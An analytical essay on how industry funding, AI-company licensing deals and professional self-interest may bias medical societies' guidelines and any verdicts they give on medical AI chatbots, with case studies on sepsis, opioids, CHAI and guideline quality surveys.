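Some societies still let companies fund a guideline directly. Valenzuela, Castro Ayarza and colleagues (2026) wrote *Clinical practice guideline for psoriasis management in Latin America* for the Latin American Psoriasis Society with money from Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, Novartis and UCB. They disclose the funding prominently and state that the funders had no role in the content or the decisions.

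The central recommendations don't look like what the funders would have wanted. For moderate to severe psoriasis, the panel strongly recommends starting with methotrexate, cyclosporine or acitretin, all older drugs. It reserves biologics, the newer and costlier drugs that the four companies sell, mainly for patients who cannot take a conventional treatment or do not respond to one. It lists ten biologics for those patients, in no order of preference. The funders sell six of the ten, but a panel that wanted to favor one of them would have ranked the list.

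When four competitors share the cost, their interests in beating one another partly cancel out, but they still share an interest in more patients taking biologics. That shared interest could influence the panel's less conspicuous choices. The panel sets demanding treatment targets, such as a 90% improvement on a standard severity score, and supports them largely with studies of biologics. A higher target means that more patients count as failures, and the panel allows a patient to move on after a single conventional treatment has failed for 12 to 16 weeks. Patients report a better life with clearer skin, so the target may be right, and there is no evidence that the companies influenced it.

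An AI laboratory that paid for a rubric would have the same kind of opportunity for influence. Even if the society wrote every criterion honestly, the choice of pass mark could still decide the result.

### Sepsis and opioids

In 2001 the FDA approved Xigris, Eli Lilly's drug for severe sepsis, based on one trial, after its advisory committee split evenly. Sales were disappointing, and Lilly hired a public relations firm. Lilly also supplied more than 90% of the early funding for the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an effort by critical care societies to reduce deaths from the condition. The campaign's 2004 guideline recommended Xigris for patients at high risk of death.

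Those facts are established, but the company's influence on the guideline is disputed. Peter Eichacker, Charles Natanson and Robert Danner, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health, argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2006 that Lilly had used the campaign and its guideline as marketing. The campaign's leaders denied that the company had influenced the recommendations.

In 2011 a large trial in patients with septic shock found that Xigris did not save lives, and Lilly took it off the market. The drug's failure doesn't prove that money had biased the guideline, because the 2004 panel had a published trial in which deaths fell from about 31% to 25%. Even if the panel weighed that trial honestly, Lilly benefited by paying to spread advice that included its drug. An AI laboratory could benefit in the same way by funding the society's campaign to publicise a favourable verdict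 on its chatbot.

The opioid case involves more companies and smaller sums. In 2018 the Democratic staff of a US Senate committee reported that five opioid manufacturers had given nearly $9 million to 14 patient groups and professional societies between 2012 and 2017. The American Academy of Pain Medicine received about $1.2 million and the American Pain Society almost $1 million. The manufacturers also paid more than $1.6 million to physicians affiliated with these groups.

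Those payments are documented, but their effect is disputed. The committee's staff argued that the groups had amplified messages encouraging opioid use. Several of the groups had also criticised the prescribing limits that federal health officials recommended in 2016. Local governments alleged in lawsuits that manufacturers had used the pain societies as fronts, and that companies paid the American Academy of Pain Medicine $25,000 a year for seats on a corporate council. The American Pain Society denied wrongdoing and filed for bankruptcy in 2019, citing litigation costs, so no court ruled on the claims against it.

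Pain specialists had their own reasons to favour opioids, since they treat patients whose pain little else relieves. Manufacturers may just have funded people who already agreed with them. But the funding still changes the debate, because it pays for the conferences and courses that spread their opinion to other doctors.

### Societies' deals with AI companies

AI companies mostly do business with specialty societies by licensing their content. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search engine that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, has made many of these deals:

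- The American Diabetes Association (2025) announced a collaboration to bring its standards of care to OpenEvidence's users.
- The American Academy of Pediatrics has made findings from its journals available, along with content from its handbook on infectious diseases.
- The American Society of Clinical Oncology has a licence agreement under which, as OpenEvidence announced, its guidelines, figures and flowcharts appear in answers.
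- The National Comprehensive Cancer Network also licenses its guidelines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.
- The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists is sharing its clinical guidance under what OpenEvidence calls a strategic collaboration.
- The American Medical Association's 13 journals supply their full text under a multi-year agreement, which EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence strikes content partnership deal with JAMA* describes.

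Some deals go beyond content. The American College of Cardiology (2025) and OpenEvidence are convening a group of cardiovascular clinicians to study what clinicians ask OpenEvidence's search engine and explore ways to improve how the college develops clinical guidance. The college and the company are also planning a podcast, and OpenEvidence will help present new technology at the college's annual meeting. The American Academy of Otolaryngology's foundation is using OpenEvidence's technology to update its guidelines for ear, nose and throat specialists (OpenEvidence, 2026). The Massachusetts Medical Society lists the company as a corporate supporter in *MMS Corporate Supporter*.

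The American Academy of Ophthalmology's deal with OpenEvidence has the clearest public terms. Eyes On Eyecare (2026) reports that the academy describes the deal as a licence and keeps sole intellectual and financial responsibility for developing its guidelines. That would prevent OpenEvidence from paying for a guideline directly. However, the academy's chief executive told Eyewire that data on how people use the product will help the academy identify gaps and set priorities. These data may be very useful, since a society rarely sees what its members look up during a clinic. But the company could withdraw the data as well as its money, and supplying them gives it some influence over which topics the academy takes up.

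The licensing fees do not appear to be public. OpenEvidence is free for verified clinicians and earns its money from pharmaceutical advertising, according to IPHoster's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a wiki entry and so a weak source for a company's finances. If this is right, a society that licenses its guidelines to OpenEvidence could be receiving drug companies' money indirectly, and neither its panellists' declarations nor a list of its sponsors would show it.

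OpenAI and Google do not appear to have announced similar licences with specialty societies, though they may have private ones. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI accelerates its healthcare push with another AI launch*, OpenAI's product for clinicians draws on clinical guidelines, but the company did not specify which ones.

A content licence could distort a validation even if the graders were fair. Suppose a psychiatric society licenses its guideline on stopping antidepressants to one AI company, then bases a rubric on the same text. That company's model can retrieve the guideline and repeat its schedule for reducing the dose. A competitor's model might give equally safe advice based on newer research but lose points for departing from the schedule, so the scores would partly reflect which company had licensed the guideline.

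Many of the medical societies that might judge explainable AI under the American Medical Association's policy now have an AI company as a business partner, and so does the association itself, through its journals. None of this shows that a deal has changed a verdict, and societies have not yet published the kind of verdict that a deal might change.

### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US nonprofit industry coalition that began in 2021, produced the most ambitious plan for outside validation of medical AI. Its members include hospitals, technology companies, startups and medical societies. CHAI is not a professional body, but it has a similar organisational conflict of interest because its members build and buy the products to be validated.

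In late 2023, the coalition's leaders proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test AI tools before hospitals bought them. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that they had roughly 30 in mind, spread across the country to reflect its different populations. According to Reader (2024), the coalition said in March 2024 that it would help establish laboratories by the end of that summer. Its members included Google, Microsoft, Johns Hopkins University and the Mayo Clinic.

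CHAI would have certified the laboratories that tested the products. CHAI (2024) released draft rules that October, based on ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. The rules required disclosure of any conflicts of interest between laboratories and AI developers. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* makes the stronger claim that the standard helps to ensure that laboratories are free of commercial conflicts. Disclosure alone can't ensure this, because a hospital laboratory could declare that its hospital owned shares in a developer and then test that developer's product.

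The coalition also promised to make test results public, which would have stopped a company from hiding a bad score. But at a meeting in October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing who the laboratories' main customers would be, who would pay for tests, and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. Fierce Healthcare reports that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was meanwhile telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

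### Would incumbents police their rivals?

Startups and their investors feared that the coalition's biggest members would control their access to the market. Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* that four Republican members of Congress warned that the labs would lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* describes roughly 15 working groups, led by researchers from companies such as Amazon, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft.

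Large companies could benefit from expensive validation even if nobody rigged a test. If a thorough validation cost $200,000, Microsoft would hardly notice, while a startup with $2 million in funding would spend a tenth of it. A working group could therefore protect its members from competition even if it sincerely wanted rigorous testing.

Two federal health officials sat on CHAI's board as nonvoting members. The AI Healthcare Working Group (2024) called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a July letter. Both officials left the board the same month.

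Anderson replied that the coalition's 3,000 members included startups and smaller health care providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025). He told Fierce Healthcare that people had mistaken an interest in transparency for a wish to be a regulator or gatekeeper. The membership figure is only a partial answer to the charge, since influence depends more on who funds the coalition and leads its working groups.

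CHAI's funding included pledges of $1.25 million from founding health systems, among them Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. One startup also told Fierce Healthcare that some startups share revenue with CHAI, on undisclosed terms, instead of paying a membership fee. This arrangement creates a conflict of interest that favours those startups, because CHAI earns more when their products sell.

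The federal government reversed its position. Under President Biden, the FDA's commissioner supported the plan, and health officials promoted it until the administration's last days. In October 2025, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary rejected it in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, writing that the health department would not let CHAI or any other private group act as a government-backed regulator, nor make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. warned of a "regulatory cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. O'Neill later said that AI companies could speak to the department directly, where "you don't pay dues to anyone", quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government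 and AI*.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is compatible with this position, since the agency would still decide whether a device can be sold.

### What became of the laboratories

The network had collapsed before O'Neill and Makary attacked it. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea fell apart in early 2025, as hospitals explained that their main difficulty was supervising AI tools after buying them. One of the country's wealthiest hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI didn't announce a change of direction until that June, when Anderson was still telling members that the laboratories were "not dead". He now considers the concept a misstep.

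The political attack did cost the coalition Microsoft and Amazon, which left after the op-ed. Anderson says no health care providers left.

CHAI turned to recommending companies that help hospitals manage their AI. It vetted these companies, which agreed to its standards and built its products into their software. In February 2026, CHAI told them to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified while it rebranded the programme. One partner, BeeKeeper AI, came closer to the original plan by using data from two medical schools to test different vendors' heart failure algorithms.

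The coalition's other main project is with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. In June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025) announced that the two would write guidance and create a certification, and they published their first guidance that September. The voluntary certification followed a year after the announcement (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). In August 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, became the first to earn it (Digital Health Insights, *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification*, 2026).

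This certification covers how a hospital governs AI. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that it does not cover individual products or uses. A certified hospital should have someone monitoring its chatbot, but possibly no one has assessed what it tells a patient who wants to stop sertraline.

Certification brings back the problem of fees. URAC, a rival accreditor, planned separate accreditations for health care providers and AI developers. Its chief executive argued in TechTarget's *Exploring industry efforts to guide health AI adoption, use* for oversight by "someone who doesn't have conflicts of interest". But an accreditor that depends on applicants' fees has an organisational conflict of interest, even if its reviewers are independent. An applicant that expects to fail can also try a competitor.

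Fierce Healthcare reports that the American Heart Association, which also publishes clinical guidelines, is setting up a laboratory with the company Dandelion Health to validate AI that predicts cardiovascular disease. The project is much smaller than CHAI's network and has a clearer purpose. But the association receives almost $200 million a year in corporate support by Ioannidis's figures, so its donors could include companies that make or compete with the products it tests.

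CHAI itself still wants more testing. In July 2026, it launched an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI, according to *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), Anderson discussed the schemes that US states are setting up to test medical AI. He told Hughes that the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that its tools work. The assurance laboratories would have supplied that proof.

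## Does a profession's own interest bias its verdicts?

A specialty society that takes no industry money can still have a stake in its panel's verdict on an AI system. It has a duty to patients and a duty to its members, who earn their living from treating them. Usually these duties are compatible. Psychiatrists and their patients both gain, for example, when insurers pay for an effective treatment. The duties conflict when the best advice is to do less, or to let someone else do the work. If a chatbot could safely guide the woman on sertraline through a gradual dose reduction, she might need fewer appointments, so a psychiatric society judging the chatbot would be judging a competitor of its members.

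Professional interest is a profession's stake in its own income, authority and scope of work. Payment registers don't record it, and recusal does little to remove it, because nearly every psychiatrist on a guideline panel shares it.

Medical associations are fairly open about serving both physicians and patients. Pierce wrote in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, on the Texas Medical Association's website, that the AMA had adopted its 2026 AI policies "to protect physicians and patients".

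Cancer treatment offers a possible example of this conflict. *Guidelines on Chemotherapy in Advanced Stage Gynecological Malignancies* (2011) looked for guidelines from 224 societies and other organisations. The guidelines recommended chemotherapy for every type of cancer in the study, regardless of how well it worked. The researchers suspected that a society whose members earn money from a treatment might hesitate to advise against it. But doctors and patients facing a fatal cancer also want to try something, and we can't tell from the recommendations alone how much each motive contributed.

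### The board's power over the panel

A society's board can bring professional interest into a guideline even if the panel keeps it out. *Approval processes in evidence-based clinical practice guidelines sponsored by medical specialty societies* (Sonis and Chen, 2020) examined the 43 members of the Council of Medical Specialty Societies, which together represent 790,000 US physicians. Thirty-six had produced at least one guideline based on a systematic review with rated evidence, and Sonis and Chen read these societies' manuals and guidelines to find out who gave final approval.

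| What happens to the panel's text | Societies |
|---|---|
| The governing body must approve it, by no stated criteria | 27 (75%) |
| Another committee must approve it | 3 (8%) |
| The board must approve it, but edits need strong evidence | 1 (3%) |
| The board checks only that the panel followed the agreed method | 2 (6%) |
| The board reviews it but has no veto | 1 (3%) |
| Not clear from the documents | 2 (6%) |

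In the 27 societies, a board could reject a recommendation because the evidence was weak or because following it would cost members money, and an outsider could not tell which. This threatens editorial independence, which is the panel's freedom to base its conclusions on the evidence and patients' preferences without interference from people with other aims.

The board may never need to use its veto. A panel that wants its guideline published in the society's journal may write what it expects the board to accept, perhaps without noticing, as Sonis and Chen point out. A count of rejected guidelines would not show this influence.

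Sonis and Chen studied rules rather than decisions, and they had no evidence that a board had distorted any particular guideline. Nineteen of the 27 societies also invited comments from members, outside reviewers or a special committee before the board decided, although the board could ignore those comments. Boards have a good reason to check a panel's work, because a panel can misread the evidence or recommend something no clinic could carry out, and the guideline will carry the society's name.

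The ear, nose and throat specialists and the gastroenterologists found a reasonable compromise: the board checks only whether the panel followed the approved method. Suppose a psychiatric panel's AI rubric awards a chatbot 8 points for explaining gradual dose reduction. A board with an open-ended veto could insist on 2 points without giving a reason, whereas one that checks only the method would have to show that the panel had skipped a step to change the score.

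### Mammography and the specialties

Breast cancer screening offers a rough test of whether professional interest biases verdicts, because panels from different specialties have reached different verdicts on much the same trials. They disagree mainly about women in their forties, for whom mammograms prevent relatively few deaths and cause many false alarms. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* (2017) describes how the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts in prevention and primary care, raised its starting age for routine screening from 40 to 50 in 2009. In 2015 the American Cancer Society chose 45.

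In 2012, Norris and colleagues compared 12 guidelines, with 178 physician authors, on screening women aged 40 to 49 for breast cancer. Primary care physicians made up 38% of the members of panels that recommended routine screening and 90% of the members of panels that did not. Panels with a radiologist also seemed more likely to recommend it, but 12 guidelines were too few to rule out chance. Guidelines were more likely to favour routine screening when their lead author had recently published more on diagnosing and treating breast disease.

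Radiologists earn money from reading mammograms, so professional interest could explain these results. Differences in experience could also explain them, because a radiologist sees the tumours that screening catches, while a family doctor spends more time with healthy women frightened by a false alarm. A society that already favours screening may also appoint people who agree with it.

Income cannot be the whole explanation. *Screening mammography beliefs and recommendations* (2012), a survey of US primary care physicians, found that obstetrician-gynaecologists believed more strongly in mammography than family doctors and internists did, and were more likely to recommend it to women in their forties and women over 70. Yet gynaecologists usually send women elsewhere for the scan, so they have little money at stake. The researchers suggest they may have been following their own college's guideline,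 which recommended screening from 40 and set no age for stopping. A specialty can therefore favour a test because of training and loyalty.

A specialty can lean toward one recommendation and still be right. In 2024 the Task Force itself lowered its starting age for mammography to 40. The mammography research is good evidence that a panel's make-up helps predict its recommendation, but it offers little help in deciding which panel to believe. An AI laboratory could take it as a warning that a panel of psychiatrists and a panel of pharmacists might write noticeably different rubrics for the same chatbot.

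### Should societies write guidelines at all?

In *Professional Societies Should Abstain From Authorship of Guidelines and Disease Definition Statements* (2018), published in a journal of the American Heart Association, John Ioannidis argued that specialists should not decide how much of their own services the public needs. A panel that widens the definition of a disease can create millions of new patients at once. Writing guidelines also advances specialists' careers and brings attention to their societies' journals and conferences. He wanted societies to keep their specialists out of this work and listen to more impartial people.

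Hypertension is one of his examples. In 2017 the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and other groups lowered the threshold for diagnosing it from 140/90 to 130/80. The societies estimated that this raised the share of American adults with the condition from 32% to 46%, though few of the newly diagnosed needed drugs. The societies also had a medical reason for the change, since a large trial had found that aiming for lower blood pressure prevented deaths in people at high risk. The case shows how much power the guideline panel had, but it is weaker evidence that the panel misused that power.

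One reply to Ioannidis is that outsiders don't know enough. Sonis and Chen, who share his worry about societies' dual role, concede that it may be hard to find experts on a subject who don't belong to the relevant society. The research on FDA committees supports this reply, since average expertise fell sharply after Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts. But a panel can question specialists at length without giving them a vote, so the need for expertise is a stronger reason to consult specialists than to let them decide.

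There is some evidence for the other reply, that members won't follow outsiders. *Scrutinizing screening* (2018), a review of how primary care providers decide about mammograms, describes a US study in which providers were most influenced by their own sub-specialty's guidelines. In another study, 89.6% of physicians would order a screening test they didn't usually recommend if the specialists they worked with recommended it. Family doctors and internists in the 2012 survey endorsed the Task Force's guidelines more than any others, yet 84% of the family doctors and 81% of the internists recommended mammograms to women in their forties. But the review also cites a study in which physicians who trusted the Task Force most were significantly less likely to recommend screening at that age, so outsiders can change practice, though only among doctors who trust them.

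This second reply is much weaker for a chatbot. A guideline works only if thousands of doctors choose to follow it, but a laboratory can train and test its model on a rubric whether or not psychiatrists like the people who wrote it. Members' support still matters for tools that clinicians use themselves, because clinicians can ignore a verdict they don't respect.

Giving the job to a government agency would take the society's finances out of the decision, but Sonis and Chen warn that governments have political aims that can conflict with the evidence. For example, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA, said in September 2026 that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" (Perrone, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*). An official working under him might find it awkward to fail a popular medical chatbot.

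### When the product competes with the members

Guideline panels mostly judge things that doctors prescribe or perform, whereas AI can replace the appointment itself. The consulting firm McKinsey asserted in autumn 2026 that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care, according to *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash as debate over medical AI* (Landi, 2026). Physicians' organisations have taken several public positions since AI began to look like a competitor. Each position has a plausible safety reason and also serves the organisation's members, and outsiders cannot know which consideration weighed more.

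Kennedy also said that AI could offer a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". A day later, six groups objected to such claims. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) lists them as the AMA and the national bodies for family physicians, paediatricians, obstetrician-gynaecologists, internists and surgeons. Littrell reports that they objected on safety grounds, arguing that physicians ask questions, know the patient's circumstances and take responsibility for her care, so undermining her trust in them could harm her. For example, a patient who trusts only the chatbot might stop taking sertraline without mentioning that she relapsed the last time she tried. The statement also defends physicians' authority, which helps bring patients to the groups' members.

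The people the groups were answering also had interests. OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor the summit where Kennedy spoke, and an OpenAI executive told attendees that failing to get a second opinion from AI was malpractice. Earlier that month, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had concluded in *JAMA*, the AMA's own journal, that AI alone would probably do medicine's cognitive work better than physicians, even those using AI. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies they relied on were simulations rather than blinded experiments, which is a fair criticism of the evidence regardless of what the AMA stands to lose.

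In March 2026 a physician submitted a resolution, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), to the AMA's section for private practices. It asked the AMA to draft model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and against independent licences for AI "providers". In November the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

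The resolution's preamble mentions several benefits of AI and then lists attempts to give it more independence, including a Utah pilot in which the company Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions on its own. It cites no case of harm and no error rate. Its safety argument comes from existing AMA policy, under which a qualified human should usually be able to step in and override an AI, and should do so earlier when the potential for harm is greater. Few people would dispute that for a risky decision, but the policy defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. A nurse practitioner who prescribes antidepressants every day would not count, even in a state that lets her practise without a physician. The definition therefore protects physicians from competition by both AI and nurse practitioners.

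The AMA dealt differently with nurses in June 2026, when its delegates voted to fund independent studies comparing patient outcomes under physician-led care with those under practitioners who work without a physician. The AMA clearly prefers one answer, but the studies could still prove it wrong. A similar comparison of prescription renewals in Utah would do more to settle the licensing question than a ban.

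The AMA has sometimes made AI's role depend on evidence. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, described an August framework that requires doctors to remain central to care. In October, Bruce (2026) reported on a framework that takes the more open position stated in the article's title, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. A society that says in advance what evidence would change its mind gives outsiders some way to check whether safety is driving its verdicts, which a flat rule against licences does not.

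AMA policy says that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance against them. The safety reason is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it, which is sound economics. Suppose a fault in a tool harms one patient in 10,000. A psychiatrist who uses the tool with 500 patients has about a 5% chance of ever seeing a case, while a developer with two million users can expect 200 cases. The AMA again cited patient protection as a reason when it proposed a fuller liability framework.

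The policy would also move lawsuits away from AMA members by excusing physicians who neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about a tool's quality and safety. But the economic argument does not cover a physician who ignores a clear warning or uses the tool on patients it was never meant for, because she is the one best placed to prevent the harm.

### Leniency and severity

A professional society's own interests could make it too lenient or too severe, depending on the product. Leniency is the more likely danger with tools that members already use. Littrell reports that 81% of the nearly 1,700 physicians in an AMA survey used AI professionally. A society that failed a popular tool would tell many of its members that they had been using something unacceptable, and would give patients' lawyers a document to quote. Passing it would help members argue that they had no reason for concern.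 The society may also earn money from the tool, as societies that license their guidelines to AI companies presumably do.

The criteria can favour tools that help physicians over tools that compete with them. Under the AMA policies reprinted with Tyroch's resolution, AI should support the "professional satisfaction of physicians" as well as improve patients' health and lower costs. Software that writes a psychiatrist's notes can do well on professional satisfaction, unlike a chatbot that takes her patients.

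A profession is more likely to be too harsh than too lenient when it judges tools that replace its members. A panel might require a chatbot to refer every user to a physician, or hold it to a standard that most physicians don't meet. The AMA wants insurers to pay for clinical AI only if, among other things, it fits "clinical decision-making that is familiar to physicians". Errors are easier to catch when the reasoning is familiar, but a system that reached better decisions in an unfamiliar way would fail this test.

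A society's overall pass rate could hide both biases. Suppose it judges ten tools that assist members and ten that replace them, and five in each group deserve to pass. If it passes eight of the tools that assist and two of those that replace, its overall pass rate is still 50%, as it should be. A gap between the two groups' pass rates would not prove bias either, because a patient alone with a chatbot has nobody to catch its mistakes, which may justify a stricter standard. To identify bias, researchers would need to know how good the tools were, or at least how other judges rated them.

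| What to examine | Sign of leniency | Sign of severity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with and without the source hidden | Tools members use score higher once graders know which they are | Chatbots score lower once graders know that an AI wrote the answer |
| An outside panel's verdict on the same product | The society passes tools that outsiders fail | The society fails tools that outsiders pass |
| What happens after the verdict | Approved tools harm more patients than the panel expected | Rejected tools do well in trials, or in places that allow them |
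| The board's changes to the panel's text | Changes help products that earn the society money | Changes add physician supervision without new evidence |

The blinded comparison is the cheapest test, and a society could run it before publishing any verdict. The society would mix the chatbot's answers with psychiatrists' answers, edit them to a similar length and style, and tell only some of the graders who wrote each one. Suppose graders who don't know the source fail 20% of 200 chatbot answers, and graders who do know fail 30% of 200 comparable answers. The difference of 10 percentage points would have a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 18, so a test of this size could only just detect a fairly large bias. Like a study of votes, it would miss any bias in the rubric.

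An outside panel could catch a biased rubric, but its members need to be chosen carefully. Family doctors also prescribe antidepressants, so they might share the psychiatrists' interest in not losing appointments to the chatbot. Pharmacists know the drugs and would lose less if the chatbot succeeded.

Other professions have similar interests. In many places only lawyers may give legal advice, so a bar association that failed a legal chatbot would be protecting its members' monopoly as well as the public. It could run the same blinded test on answers about wills, for example, but checking its verdicts against outcomes would take much longer, since a mistake in a will may not be discovered until the client dies.

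## How much does quality vary between guideline-making bodies?

Clinical guidelines vary so much in quality that a society's name is little help in judging whether to trust a particular verdict. Two psychiatric societies with the same income and professional interests could write very different rubrics for the sertraline chatbot if one searched the research properly and the other asked a few senior colleagues. Researchers have scored hundreds of guidelines on how carefully they were made, and some well-known organisations have scored badly.

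### How appraisers score a guideline

Most appraisers use AGREE II, a checklist of 23 items in six domains. The table summarises the items, which are listed in the AGREE II manual, the AGREE Next Steps Consortium's *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II Instrument* (2009). The last column gives the average scores of 227 rehabilitation guidelines, just over half of them from professional societies, as reported in Mao, Wang and colleagues' *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents* (2026).

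| Domain | Items | What appraisers look for | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | Clear aims, health questions and patients | 73% |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | All relevant professions on the panel, and patients' views | 52% |
| Rigour of development | 8 | A systematic search, a link from evidence to advice, outside review, a plan for updates | 49% |
| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Specific recommendations that are easy to find | 73% |
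| Applicability | 4 | Help with using the advice, its costs, and ways to monitor it | 36% |
| Editorial independence | 2 | No influence from the funder, and a record of how the panel handled competing interests | 47% |

Each appraiser rates every item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings in a domain are then added up and rescaled, so that the lowest possible total becomes 0% and the highest becomes 100%. *An Overview and Quality Assessment of European National Guidelines*, a study of guidelines on hip problems in infants, gives the formula:

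domain score = (total − lowest possible total) ÷ (highest possible total − lowest possible total) × 100%

Suppose two appraisers each rate two items on the editorial independence of a psychiatric society's guideline, so the total can range from 4 to 28. If one gives 5 and 3 and the other gives 4 and 2, the total is 14 and the score is (14 − 4) ÷ (28 − 4), or 42%.

The AGREE Research Trust's *AGREE II Instrument* page recommends at least two appraisers and preferably four. It also advises against merging the six scores into one, though many surveys do. A merged score can hide a serious weakness. For example, a clearly written guideline from a panel with undisclosed funding may get an average score.

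AGREE II rates how a panel worked and how well it reported that work, so a score does not show whether a recommendation is right. Researchers who had failed 25 guidelines on children's dentistry conceded in their 2025 *Reply to* a critical letter that those guidelines might still contain sound advice. In another project, 322 appraisers rated the recommendations of 161 guidelines directly, for qualities such as clinical relevance and attention to patients' values. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the AGREE II scores (below 0.30 in five of the six domains). Noise probably explains some of that weakness, since the appraisers had not been trained.

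Editorial independence scores are especially easy to misread because they depend heavily on disclosure. A guideline that doesn't mention money gets the lowest score even if no company paid for it. A guideline funded by four drug companies could still score quite well if it named them, stated that they had no influence and explained how the panel dealt with its members' conflicts of interest.

Even trained appraisers can disagree badly. Mao and colleagues had four people study the manual and practise first, yet their first-round agreement ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 across the domains, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement rose to at least 0.84 after the team held consensus meetings and wrote a workbook with examples of what deserved a high, low or very low mark. Some of the improvement must have come from scoring guidelines the appraisers had already discussed.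 But the workbook also raised an AI model's agreement with the experts from 0.61 to 0.71, and the model had not been part of those discussions. A society that supplies psychiatrists to grade a chatbot's answers should expect similar disagreement if it gives them only a list of criteria.

### What the surveys found

In a 2000 Lancet paper, Grilli and colleagues surveyed 431 guidelines that specialty societies had issued between 1988 and 1998. They checked whether each guideline described who had taken part, explained how the panel had searched for studies, and graded its recommendations by the strength of the evidence. Only 5% met all three of these basic criteria.

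Kung and colleagues (2012) checked a random sample of guidelines from a US government database against a longer list, the standards for trustworthy guidelines that the US Institute of Medicine had issued in March 2011. The typical guideline met 44% of the standards (American Medical News, 2012), and barely a third of those from subspecialty societies met more than half. The panels had finished their work before they could have read the standards, so the survey measured what societies did without being told. The result is still unflattering, because the standards included basic practices such as reporting conflicts of interest, which fewer than half of the guidelines did.

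Appraisers used the original AGREE checklist to score 626 guidelines published between 1980 and 2007. The pooled scores averaged 43% for rigour and 30% for editorial independence, the only domain that did not improve over the period. Medical societies wrote 62% of these guidelines, and scored lower than government agencies and international bodies in every domain except editorial independence. So the societies had weaker methods than the other bodies, but poor disclosure was common to all of them.

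Appraisers don't seem to give editorial independence much weight. *Improvement evident, but still necessary in clinical practice guideline quality* (2017) pooled scores for 415 guidelines from 1992 to 2014 and found that editorial independence had no significant effect on whether appraisers recommended a guideline. A laboratory that reads "recommended after AGREE II appraisal" in a society's publicity should therefore check the guideline's editorial independence score.

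These averages conceal large differences between organisations that address the same question. *Guideline of guidelines*, a 2025 appraisal, compared 11 guidelines on how often men should repeat the PSA test, a blood test used to look for prostate cancer. The scores for five of them were:

| Guideline maker | Rigour | Editorial independence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Council Australia | 83% | 96% | 88% |
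| American Urological Association | 83% | 92% | 78% |
| European Association of Urology and partners | 69% | 100% | 71% |
| Canadian Urological Association | 75% | 50% | 68% |
| American Cancer Society | 31% | 0% | 48% |

The American Cancer Society is probably the most famous name in the table. Its 0% means the appraisers gave the lowest possible mark on both items, which may only reflect missing statements about funding and conflicts of interest. The 31% for rigour is harder to excuse. These scores don't show how good the society's other guidelines are, but a reader who relied on its reputation would have had no warning that this one scored poorly.

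### Has quality risen?

Guideline quality has probably improved over time, though slowly and not everywhere. Mao and colleagues called a guideline high quality if it scored at least 60% in every domain except applicability. Of the 84 rehabilitation guidelines published since 2021, 20 (24%) reached that level, compared with 12 of the 143 earlier ones (8%). *Quality of guidelines for infection management in sepsis* (2025) found that rigour had risen markedly over time, and scored every guideline it examined above 60% overall. In *Quality of undifferentiated chest pain evaluation and diagnosis guidelines* (2024), the score for editorial independence rose from 10% in the oldest group to a still poor 39% in the newest.

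Bowel disease is a partial exception. *Quality assessment of Clinical Practice Guidelines (CPG) for the diagnosis and treatment* of inflammatory bowel disease (2022) compared guidelines from 2012–2017 with those from 2018–2022. The average rigour score rose from 67% to 71%, but the study included only 26 guidelines, so the difference could easily be chance.

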